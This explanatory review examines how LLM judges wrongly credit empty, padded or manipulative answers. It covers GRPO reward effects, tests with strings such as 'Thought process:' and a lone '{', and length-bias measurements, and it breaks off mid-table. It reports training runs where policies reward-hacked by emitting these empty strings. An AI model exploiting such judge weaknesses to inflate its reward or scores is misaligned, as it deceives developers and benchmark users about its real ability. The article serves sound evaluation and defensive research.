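# False positives in LLM-as-judge scoring: how empty, long and manipulated answers earn high scores, and what that does to training and benchmarks

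## How an LLM judge scores an answer and what a false positive is

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores, compares or accepts text from another model. On a benchmark, the judge's verdicts are combined into a score that people use to compare models. In reinforcement learning, the verdicts serve as the reward, and training makes the model being trained, called the policy, more likely to repeat outputs that received high rewards. A judge that credits a bad answer inflates the score on a benchmark. In reinforcement learning, it inflates the reward and also makes the policy more likely to write similar answers.

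People turned to LLM judges because programs can check so few kinds of answers. A program can run code against tests or compare a final number with an answer key, but one that matches strings may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. The rule-based checkers they cover accept on average 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35% to 58% on general-science questions. Essays and medical advice have no fixed answer to match. Older metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that a text shares with a reference text, which misses coherence and creativity, according to *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024). Human graders are slow and expensive. An LLM judge costs less, and it can apply new criteria whenever the task changes.

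According to Li and colleagues, the judge's prompt contains the answer under evaluation, the type of evaluation, the criteria and, optionally, a reference, which is an answer known to be correct or good. Judging with a reference is called reference-based. In reference-free judging, the judge has only its own knowledge and the source material to rely on. The judge returns a result, sometimes with an explanation or suggestions for improvement. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines the judge in much the same way, as a function of the samples and a context that holds instructions, criteria and examples. Both definitions separate the answer from the instructions, but in practice the model receives them as one run of text, so the content of the answer can affect how the judge applies the instructions.

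The prompt may also leave out the question or much of the response. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used LLM judges as verifiers (judges that only rule an answer correct or incorrect) on mathematics problems. The prompts contained the reference and the policy's last boxed answer, or the last 1,000 characters of the response if there was no box. The prompts for four of the seven judges did not include the question.

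### The four formats

An LLM judge's verdict usually takes one of four forms. A false positive is a verdict that gives an answer credit it doesn't deserve, and it looks different in each form.

The simplest scoring method is accept or reject. The judge outputs yes or no, and a script converts this verdict to 1 or 0. A false positive here is a wrong answer that receives a 1.

A judge can score an answer on a numerical scale. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, find that scales of 1 to 3, 1 to 5 and 1 to 10 are common, as are continuous scales from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100. With numerical scores, there is no sharp line between a right verdict and a wrong one. A 7 for an answer that deserves a 5 is too high, but whether it counts as a false positive depends on where the user of the score sets the threshold.

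In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one. Some prompts allow a tie, and some distinguish a tie between two good answers from a tie between two bad ones. A false positive in this format is a win for the worse answer. Gu and colleagues cite work in which LLM judges agree with people more closely on pairs than on scores. But a prompt with only two options forces a winner even when both answers are worthless, so a win doesn't show that an answer is good. Li and colleagues also warn that a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4 but not prefer the first in a direct comparison, or may prefer A to B and B to C but not A to C.

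The fourth format is the rubric, a list of weighted criteria. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and a formula combines the marks into one score. Suppose a rubric for a medical answer gives five points for naming the right drug, three for the dose and two for a warning about side effects. If the answer names the wrong drug and the judge marks that criterion as met, this one false positive gives the answer half the total points. Rubrics also add another source of error, because a judge can mark every criterion correctly and still give a poor answer a high score if the rubric omits something important.

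### Error rates, noise and bias

A false negative is the opposite error, in which the judge denies credit to an answer that deserves it. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of undeserving answers that the judge accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of deserving answers that it rejects. The FPR is therefore different from the share of all answers that are false positives and from the share of accepted answers that are undeserving.

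Reported false-positive rates vary widely. Gupta and Joshi cite an LLM verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers on the same set and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. They also cite a reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, with a false-positive rate of only 2.0% and a false-negative rate of 39.2%. The 2.0% comes from a test set whose wrong answers the experimenters made by corrupting correct ones. A judge that catches an altered number may still accept a confident paragraph that contains no solution. A false-positive rate therefore means little without a description of the wrong answers used to measure it.

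Two judges with the same FPR can also err in different ways. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) separates random noise from systematic error. With random noise, the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct. Researchers simulate it by flipping verdicts with a fixed probability. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), for example, describes experiments that credited wrong answers 10% of the time and denied credit to correct ones 20% of the time. A systematic error depends on other features of the question or answer, such as a keyword, a format or how close a wrong number is to the right one. A policy can learn to trigger a systematic error, for instance by writing the keyword, but it cannot learn to trigger a random one, because every wrong answer has the same chance of being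 credited.

Length bias is a systematic error of this kind, in which a judge prefers the longer of two equally good answers. The main difficulty is deciding whether the answers are equally good, because longer answers often do contain more. One scoring prompt that Gu and colleagues reproduce lists "level of details" among the qualities to rate. A judge that follows this prompt will favour many longer answers, but this is length bias only when the extra words add nothing.

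### How a verdict becomes a training signal

Many training runs turn verdicts into updates through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, 64 in the original experiments and 8 in those of Lyu and colleagues, and the judge or another reward model scores every one. The advantage of answer i is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

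Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of answer i, and r is the set of rewards for the whole group. Every token (word or piece of a word) in the answer receives this same advantage. Training raises the probability of the tokens if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative, with a stronger effect the further the advantage is from zero. The advantage therefore compares an answer only with the other answers to the same prompt.

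Suppose that all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong and the judge accepts one of them. Under the version of the formula that Lyu and colleagues use, the accepted answer gets an advantage of about 2.5 and each of the other seven gets about −0.35. These values would be the same if the accepted answer were correct. The policy has no other information about correctness, so training moves it towards the false positive as strongly as it would towards a correct answer. *DeepSeekMath* notes that training algorithms of this sort rely fully on the reward signal, and that even PRM800K, a carefully annotated set of reasoning steps, contains about 20% wrong labels.

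A mistaken acceptance changes the policy most where correct answers are scarce, because the size of the change depends on how rare acceptance is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation magnifies advantages when nearly all the answers in a group are right or nearly all are wrong. When most answers fail, the few accepted ones benefit. Lyu and colleagues found that, early in training, their more vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. As a result, an accepted answer had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on the hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on the easy ones.

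When all the answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. This is one consequence of saturation, which here means that most answers get nearly the same top score, so the score no longer separates them. The term has no settled definition in this literature. Egashira and colleagues use it in passing for a reward that quickly reaches its maximum, and people also call a benchmark saturated once the best models solve nearly all of it. Under the definition used here, a judge that gives every answer a nine is saturated whether the answers are good or bad.

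### Why 95% accuracy can mislead

Take 1,000 answers, of which 10% are correct, and a judge that accepts 95% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Wrong answers | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All answers | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The judge gives the right verdict on 950 of 1,000 answers, an accuracy of 95%, but 45 of the 140 answers it accepts (32%) are wrong. Wrong answers outnumber correct ones nine to one, so accepting just 5% of the 900 wrong answers produces 45 false positives, alongside the 95 correct answers it accepts. If the policy got half its answers right, the same judge would still be 95% accurate, but only 5% of the accepted answers would be wrong. If the policy got 1% right, accuracy would again be 95%, but 84% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

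At this error rate, a benchmark reports a score of 14% when the true score is 10%, and a score of 5% for a model that never answers correctly. In training, nearly a third of the answers rewarded at the start are wrong. If the 45 errors were random, they would share no feature for the policy to learn. Training would be less efficient, but the FPR would stay at 5% whatever the policy wrote.

The 45 accepted wrong answers might instead share a feature, such as the same confident opening phrase. In this case, the judge accepts every wrong answer that opens with the phrase and rejects the other 855. GRPO reinforces the phrase each time. Later in training, out of every 1,000 answers, the policy writes 450 wrong answers with the phrase, 450 wrong answers without it, and still 100 correct ones. The judge accepts 95 of the correct answers and all 450 with the phrase. Its FPR is now 450 out of 900,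 or 50%, and 83% of the answers it accepts are wrong. The average reward has risen from 0.14 to about 0.55, but the policy solves no more problems than at the start.

The judge's FPR is an average over kinds of wrong answer, here 0% for one kind and 100% for the other, weighted by how often the policy produces each. Training changed those weights but not the judge, so the 5% no longer describes the judge in use. How soon a pattern starts spreading rapidly depends on what Lyu and colleagues call its exposure, which is how often the policy produces it multiplied by how often the judge wrongly accepts it.

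Egashira and colleagues produced such a shift on purpose by training two small models on sums of decimal numbers, with a verifier altered to accept wrong answers close enough to the right one. The FPR rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned the reward, and the models stopped improving at a lower level than they reached with a correct verifier. When the researchers halved the range of accepted errors, allowing only those above or only those below the true value, the verifier began with a lower FPR but the models ended up worse. The FPR measured before training therefore did not predict which of the two verifiers would produce better models.

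These errors were artificial and the task was arithmetic. For naturally occurring errors, Gupta and Joshi cite a reference-free verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from the strongest, so its false positive rate rose from 32% to 83%. The verifier was measured outside reinforcement learning, and for judges with a reference answer, they still call the loss of accuracy during training a hypothesis. *DeepSeekMath* had already warned in 2024 that an old reward model may no longer suffice as the policy changes, and it tried retraining the reward model on the policy's newer outputs.

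Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its reward by exploiting errors or gaps in how the reward is computed, without making the intended improvement. Skalse, Howe and colleagues first treated the idea formally in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They compare a proxy reward, which training optimises, with the true reward, which the designers care about, and call the pair hackable if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In their example, a household robot ought to clean three rooms but earns a reward only for the attic. The proxy therefore ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning only the other two rooms, while the true reward ranks them the other way. Practically any imperfect judge is hackable in this sense, so the definition doesn't settle whether a given training run will go wrong.

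*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a narrower definition, under which reward hacking occurs only when the optimised policy has a lower true reward than a base policy. If the base policy is the one before training, the policy with the confident phrase does not count as reward hacking under this definition, since it still solves 100 problems in 1,000. It does count under the broader definition used here. It would count under both once the phrase began to displace correct answers. This happened in the training run of Zhao and colleagues (2025), which, according to Gupta and Joshi, collapsed into answers containing only an opening phrase.

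## Measuring how often a judge accepts empty answers

The first test to run on a judge is to submit empty answers and count how many it accepts. An empty answer is a blank space, a punctuation mark or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:" with nothing after it. None of these can be correct, so every acceptance is a false positive and nobody has to label any data.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, developed this test after the training collapse mentioned above. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions from WebInstructSub, using REINFORCE, which, like GRPO, makes rewarded outputs more likely. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each response with a reference answer and returned YES or NO. Partway through training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When the team gave the trained model 5,000 other questions, 94.26%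 of its responses were just "Thought Process:" and another 3% were "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge accepted about 90% of the responses, so to anyone watching only the reward, the model appeared to solve nine problems in ten.

### How to run the test

The test needs a list of strings, a set of problems with reference answers, and the judge exactly as it will run in production. For each pattern, Lyu and colleagues submitted one fixed string as the answer to 471 mathematics problems, with the same prompt and decoding settings they later used in training.

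The set of ten strings that Zhao's team used is a good starting list. Four are a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. Three are the English openers "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and "Solution", and the other three are the Chinese, Japanese and Spanish words for "solution". A lone "{" is worth adding because *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that a policy discovered it during training. The usual opening sentences of the policy being trained are also worth adding, since it already produces them without exploration.

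The problems should come from the domain where the judge will be used. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% of Zhao and colleagues' empty answers on general exam questions but 28.2% on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The number of problems also matters, because if a judge accepts a string on none of n problems, its true acceptance rate for that string could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence), or 0.6% for 471 problems.

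Small differences in the prompt can change the result greatly. Lyu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct accepted the answer "Thought process:" on 86% of their problems. Zhao and colleagues tested the same judge with the same string, and their highest rate on any of five datasets was 12.1%. Both prompts left out the question, but Zhao and colleagues required a bare YES or NO, while Lyu and colleagues let the judge reason before its verdict. The problems also differed. A published rate is therefore a poor substitute for testing the judge with one's own prompt. The test should also include the code that extracts the answer and parses the verdict. If production samples verdicts at random instead of taking the most likely token, the test should do the same.

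The results should give a rate for each string, because an average can hide large differences. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, GPT-4o accepted a comma 0.3% of the time and "Let's solve this problem step by step." 53.6% of the time, while its average over the ten strings was 21.5%. A policy can exploit the judge with one string that works, so the highest rate matters more than the average. Even an average over very similar strings can mislead. Huang and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B accepted 8.3% of answers made of empty symbols. With the same prompt template, Lyu and colleagues measured 69% for "{" alone and found gaps of up to 67 percentage points between a string's rate and the average for its type.

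A judge that rejects everything would pass this test, so the test needs correct answers as a control. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had the lowest false-positive rate in its family, but its verdicts barely agreed with GPT-4o's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.10 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

Counting acceptances suits judges that give yes-or-no verdicts. For judges that give graded scores, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a test that uses texts of known quality, ranging from faithful and partial to padded, bare and wrong. The test measures the share of pairs in which the judge scores the worse text higher, counting ties as half. A judge that scores at random would get 50%.

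### Which judges accept empty answers

Zhao and colleagues tested their ten strings on twelve judges, using two general-subject datasets and three mathematics datasets (GSM8K, the high-school problems of MATH, and AIME). Each judge saw the question, the reference answer and the empty answer. The prompt for the general-purpose models told them to output NO if a solution was "unclear, incomplete, or ambiguous", so these models violated an explicit instruction whenever they accepted an empty answer.

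The table gives the percentage of empty answers that each judge accepted, averaged over the ten strings. The last column shows the highest rate for any one string on any one dataset. The last five judges are models fine-tuned for judging.

| Judge | Multi-subject | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 | 95.1 |
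| Llama-3-8B | 55.0 | 83.0 | 79.1 | 85.6 | 82.0 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 | 53.6 |
| o1 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 37.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 57.7 |
| Omni-Judge | 19.6 | 16.1 | 8.5 | 23.4 | 3.7 | 54.1 |
| General-Verifier | 4.6 | 6.1 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 87.0 |
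| Multi-sub RM | 0.1 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.5 |
| Master-RM-32B | 0.1 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.4 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 |

The two Llama models accepted most empty answers on every dataset. The proprietary models did much better on average, but each had at least one string that it often accepted. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space on 57.7% of MATH problems and on none of the multi-subject questions. General-Verifier had the widest gap between its average and its worst case. On AIME it accepted "Thought process:" 87.0% of the time and "Solution" 0.1% of the time, so it would have looked safe in a test that used only "Solution".

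### Larger judges, written reasoning and missing questions

Zhao and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5 and found that larger models were not consistently harder to fool. The false-positive rate was lowest at 0.5 billion parameters, rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. They recommend mid-sized judges for this reason.

That advice may hold only for their prompt. Huang and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-72B, using 13 types of empty or manipulative answer. It accepted 1.2% of these answers on average, compared with 66.8% in Zhao's experiments. The two studies used different strings and problems, but also different prompts. Huang's prompt for general-purpose models left out the question and told the judge to reject nonsensical answers.

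The missing question probably explains much of the gap. When Zhao's team removed the question from their own prompt, the average false positive rate for Qwen2.5-72B fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, from 54.0% to zero on AIME and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. It fell much less on NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, from 62.3% to 50.1%. They recommend leaving out the question for mathematics but advise caution elsewhere, because a judge often needs the question to decide whether two differently worded answers are equivalent. They report only false positives for this change, so the judge may also have rejected more correct answers.

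Asking the judge to reason before its verdict had mixed effects. Zhao's team had four judges write out their reasoning, sampled five verdicts for each answer and took the majority. This lowered the overall average rate at which Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty answers from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised that of Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%. On GSM8K, the smaller model's rate rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. Llama-3-8B's rate on MATH fell from 85.6% to 42.5%. The experiment changed the reasoning and the voting together, so their effects can't be separated.

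Voting alone reduces occasional mistakes but makes frequent ones more common, so it doesn't help against a string that the judge usually accepts. If a judge accepts a string in 20% of samples on some problem, the majority of five independent samples will accept it only 6% of the time. If the judge accepts it in 80% of samples, the majority will accept it 94% of the time.

### Why a more accurate verifier was easier to exploit

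Huang and colleagues examined the errors that rule-based and model-based verifiers make in mathematics. When the rule-based verifiers accepted an answer, it was correct more than 99% of the time. Their main error, described earlier, was rejecting correct answers written in unexpected notation, and this became more common as the models writing the answers grew stronger.

LLM verifiers can recover some of the correct answers that rules reject. The team gave responses that the rules had rejected to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with no special training for the task. It accepted about half of the correct ones, and roughly two thirds of the answers it accepted were correct. The team then built a hybrid verifier in which the LLM checks only the answers that the rules reject. A policy trained with the hybrid averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0%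 for one trained with the rules alone.

To improve the LLM, the researchers fine-tuned it on about 20,000 of its own judgments that agreed with GPT-4o's. On the responses that the rules had rejected, its recall (the share of correct answers it accepts) rose from 49% to 62%, and its precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) rose from 68% to 73%. But when they trained a policy against a hybrid containing this better verifier, the reward rose sharply after about 450 iterations while the reward computed with GPT-4o's verdicts fell. The policy had begun to write a lone "{" or long stretches of gibberish. Its best checkpoint averaged 55.6%, barely higher than training with the rules alone, and accuracy later collapsed. On a second dataset, the result was 55.5%, compared with 58.7% for the rules. The two rewards did not diverge this way for the policy trained with the original,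 less accurate LLM.

The fine-tuning data help to explain this. They came from a strong model's real attempts at problems, so the verifier learned to tell good attempts from bad ones but had little reason to reject a lone "{". Huang and colleagues later tested the verifier before and after fine-tuning. Its average acceptance rate rose modestly for empty symbols, from 23.6% to 29.5%, and fell for gibberish, from 20.8% to 10.6%. A collapse would not have been visible in either average, but Lyu and colleagues found much larger increases when they measured single strings. Acceptance of "{" rose from 13% of problems to 63%, and acceptance of "Thought process:" rose from 37% to 61%.

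Fine-tuning may not be the only cause of the fine-tuned verifier's higher false-positive rate. Both teams included the question in the fine-tuned verifier's prompt but left it out of the original model's prompt. Zhao's results suggest that this difference alone could raise the false-positive rate. Using the same prompt for both verifiers would make the comparison cleaner.

### Three proposed explanations

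Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves. They noticed that Claude 4 Sonnet sometimes compared the reference with its own solution, although the prompt told it to use the submitted answer. A judge that does this finds a match whenever it solves the problem correctly, whatever the submission contains. The effect of removing the question fits this explanation, since the judge then has nothing to solve. Qwen2.5-72B also accepted empty answers less often on AIME than on GSM8K, which fits because AIME problems are much harder. But Llama-3-8B accepted 82.0% of empty answers on AIME, even though a model of that size probably solves very few of those problems.

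The authors call their evidence partial. Removing the question also removes the context that makes "Solution" look like the start of an answer, so the experiment can't show whether the judge accepts "Solution" because it solves the problem itself or because the word looks like the start of an answer. Comparing acceptance rates on problems the judge can and cannot solve would be more informative.

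One explanation is that judges credit text that looks like the opening of a good solution. Zhao's team searched about 1.5 million sentences and words for phrases close in meaning to their English openers, and tried six of them on GPT-4o. On GSM8K, GPT-4o accepted "Let's do this step by step." 50.0% of the time, "Solution:" 36.6% of the time and "The solution" 7.6% of the time. Phrases that could open a worked answer did better than one that only shares the topic, though six phrases are a small sample. GPT-4o also accepted a blank space on 35.9% of the same problems, which resemblance doesn't explain.

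Huang and colleagues instead point to the reasoning that many judges write before giving a verdict, because a confident submission can steer it. They contrast these judges with xVerify, a verifier trained to output its verdict directly. Its two versions accepted at most 1.1% of the answers in any of six representative patterns. When the larger version supplied part of the training reward, the reward stayed within 0.004 of the one computed with GPT-4o, and the policy kept improving.

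Direct output can't be the whole reason for xVerify's robustness. Zhao's prompt also forbade any explanation before the verdict, and Llama-3-70B still accepted 80.6% of empty answers under it. xVerify's training may matter more. Huang's team also suggest that a model trained only to separate correct from incorrect answers may learn to ignore style. But they compared existing verifiers that differ in both training and output, so their comparison can't separate the two causes. For now, the evidence that removing the question helps in mathematics is stronger than the evidence for any explanation of why it helps.

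### Why benchmark accuracy misses the problem

Developers often choose a judge by its accuracy on a benchmark of answers that people have labelled, but this accuracy doesn't show how often the judge accepts empty answers. Zhao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-72B scored 94.3% and Llama-3-70B scored 92.5% on VerifyBench, a benchmark for judges that are given a reference answer. The two models accepted 66.8% and 80.6% of empty answers, respectively. Qwen2.5-7B scored lower, at 89.1%, but accepted only 12.6%. Agreement with human graders doesn't reveal the problem either. Qwen2.5-72B had a kappa of 0.88 with them, close to GPT-4o's 0.90.

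Judge benchmarks consist mostly of real attempts, where the judge can compare a final answer with the reference. Skill at this may not carry over to empty responses, which have no answer to compare. Empty responses are also too rare in these benchmarks to affect the score much. If they made up one item in a thousand, a judge that accepted all of them would lose only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

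A judge can be both accurate and robust, as the larger xVerify model is. But each quality predicts the other poorly, and a judge with a high benchmark score can still accept a single string as a correct answer to almost every problem. Null models, which return one fixed text to every prompt, have also earned high scores on benchmarks that use judges to rank models.

### Training the judge on truncated answers

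Zhao and colleagues tried to fix this weakness by adding empty answers to a judge's training data. They started with 160,000 judged answers that other researchers had used to train Multi-sub RM. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution and kept only the first sentence. For one question, the remaining text was only a statement that "we need to find the mode, median, and average" of some donations. They labelled all these sentences NO and checked that none matched the ten test strings. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the combined 180,000 examples and called the resulting models Master-RM.

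The smaller Master-RM accepted 0.1% of the empty answers on average, compared with 12.6% for the model it started from. Most of this improvement can't come from the truncated answers, because Multi-sub RM, which was trained from the same model on the same 160,000 examples without them, averaged 1.1%. The truncated answers helped mainly with the strings that Multi-sub RM still accepted. On NaturalReasoning, for example, they reduced acceptance of "Thought process:" from 10.9% to 2.0%. Agreement with human graders was almost the same for both models, with a kappa of 0.90 for the smaller Master-RM and 0.91 for Multi-sub RM.

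So ordinary fine-tuning appears to have made this judge more robust, whereas Huang's fine-tuned verifier became more vulnerable to "{". The two projects differ in base model, data and prompt, and it isn't clear which difference matters. A judge therefore needs a new test after every round of fine-tuning.

Gupta and Joshi point out that the evidence for Master-RM comes only from fixed test sets, and that a policy under training might find strings those sets don't include. They summarise experiments by Li, Wu and Liu that tested a repaired judge during training. With the original judge, 5 of 10 runs on MATH collapsed, mostly to empty outputs. Li, Wu and Liu then searched for short strings that fooled the judge and fine-tuned it to reject them. The average number of false positives per run fell from 655 to 42, and the repair prevented all eight collapses seen across two datasets. But a fresh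 search still found strings that the repaired judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

### Newer judges

New models come out so often that most of these measurements are already old. The most recent proprietary judge in Zhao's experiments is a May 2025 version of Claude 4 Sonnet, so the table is a weak guide to current models from the same companies.

Some later judges still err towards accepting ordinary wrong answers. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, about 60% to 65% of the errors made by the three best judges (Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B) were acceptances of wrong answers. This is a share of errors, not a false-positive rate, and it doesn't measure how often these judges accept empty answers.

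Lyu and colleagues tested two 2026 models on empty answers. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a lone "{" on 84.7% of problems, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted almost none of the empty answers. Both models come from the same developer and received the same prompt, so how often a judge accepts empty answers has to be measured rather than inferred from its developer or release year.

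## Testing whether a judge rewards length

A judge that rejects every empty answer may still overrate long ones. Saying that a judge "rewards length" can mean that longer answers tend to score higher, that they score higher even when they are no better, or that adding words to an answer raises its score. Higher scores for longer answers show length bias only if the answers are equally good. In training, the effect of adding words matters most, because a policy can learn to add them.

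### Correlation, matched pairs and padding

The easiest test is to correlate the lengths of existing model answers with their scores. It needs no labels, but it can't separate length from quality. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) reports that on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, length correlates strongly with win rate whether GPT-4 or human experts judge the answers. The correlation may therefore reflect real quality, or a bias that GPT-4 and people share.

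A matched-pair test gives the judge two answers of equal quality but different length. An unbiased judge should prefer the longer answer about as often as the shorter one. *AudioJudge* (2025), a study of models that judge speech, applied this test to pairs of spoken answers that raters had called ties. Every judge it tested preferred the longer answer significantly more often than the shorter one. The bias had little effect on the ranking of models, because ties made up only about 20% of the data and no particular model benefited.

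When ties are rare, the test can use pairs with a known winner. The tester compares the judge's accuracy on pairs where the better answer is longer with its accuracy on pairs where the better answer is shorter:

length gap = accuracy (better answer longer) − accuracy (better answer shorter)

A positive gap suggests that the judge favours long answers, and a negative gap suggests that it favours short ones. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias this way. One weakness of the measure is that the two groups of pairs may differ in difficulty. If people usually prefer the longer answer, the pairs where they chose the shorter one may include more close calls and labelling mistakes. Even a judge that ignored length would then do worse on those pairs.

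A padding test lengthens an answer without adding anything useful, then asks the judge to choose between the original and the longer version or to score each one. Repetition and irrelevant text give the clearest result because no reader gains from them. Elaboration without new facts is closer to what models being trained write, but some of it may help a reader, so a preference for it is weaker evidence of bias.

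The padding must not change the formatting. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs with the same content in markdown and in plain prose. Four of them strongly favoured markdown, choosing it in 73% to 97% of the pairs in a 30-pair subsample, compared with an average of 57% for two human annotators. If the padding added headings or bullet points, the test would measure this preference as well. The judge should also see each pair in both orders, and the padded answers should stay short enough for it to read reliably.

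A judge could pass the padding test by always preferring short answers, so the test needs a control. Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length and checked that the judges preferred the complete versions. A good judge should prefer the longer answer in this control and show no preference for padding.

### The early evidence

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports an early padding test on 23 answers that contained a numbered list. The researchers had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then put the new list in front of the old one, so that five items became ten. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3%), and GPT-4 did so in two (8.7%). The judges always declared a tie between identical answers, but they often missed repetition when it was reworded.

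A list that appears twice is easy to spot, so GPT-4's low failure rate on that test doesn't show that stronger judges are free of length bias. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) tested ordinary answers instead. A small model, Vicuna-7B, wrote 100 answers to each of three creative-writing prompts, and GPT-4 compared pairs of these answers in both orders. GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. As the researchers point out, the longer answers may have been better.

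Saito and colleagues therefore turned to HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful of two conversations. GPT-4 agreed with people's choices far more often when the chosen conversation was the longer one. Their measure of bias is algebraically the same as the length gap above, and it came to 33 percentage points for GPT-4 and 43 for GPT-3.5. They also cite a study of summarisation in which GPT-4 scored summaries one at a time and gave shorter ones higher scores, so the direction of the bias can depend on the task.

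In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), researchers deliberately varied length by telling debating models to argue in 100, 200 or 300 words. The debaters' ratings, which were based on GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts, rose with the word count. A 300-word argument can contain more good points than a 100-word one, so this is a less strict test of length bias than padding an answer.

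*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) measured how much of the reward gained in training came from longer answers. The judges were reward models trained on preference data to score answers, using three datasets: WebGPT (long answers to general questions, with human preferences), Stack (technical questions, with upvotes) and RLCD (conversations, with synthetic preferences). The researchers grouped the policy's answers from before and after training by length, in 20-token ranges, and compared the average reward before and after within each range. An increase within a range can't come from longer answers, except through the small differences in length that remain inside it.

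| Data | Average tokens, before and after | Reward gain | Gain at similar length | Share of gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. When the team kept the policy closer to its starting point, which increased the overlap, the share was 15%, so length still accounted for most of the gain.

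They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. The resulting policies beat the untrained model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained with the reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%. LLMs judged these comparisons, so length bias may have inflated all of these figures, but it can't fully explain them. When the team sampled eight answers from the untrained model and kept the longest, the selected answers won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though they were longer than those of the policy trained on length alone. Training for length must have changed something else about the answers.

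### Conflicting results for newer judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on MT-Bench. For each judge, they correlated the difference in length between two answers with the verdict. No correlation exceeded 0.011, and the researchers concluded that length bias is now much smaller than the 2023 literature reported.

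Soumik ran a padding test on five judges that also appear in Norman's study. Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding facts. For each judge, the table gives the share of pairs in which it preferred the expanded version minus the share in which it preferred the original, next to the correlation Norman and colleagues report.

| Judge | Net preference for the expanded answer | Correlation on MT-Bench |
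|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
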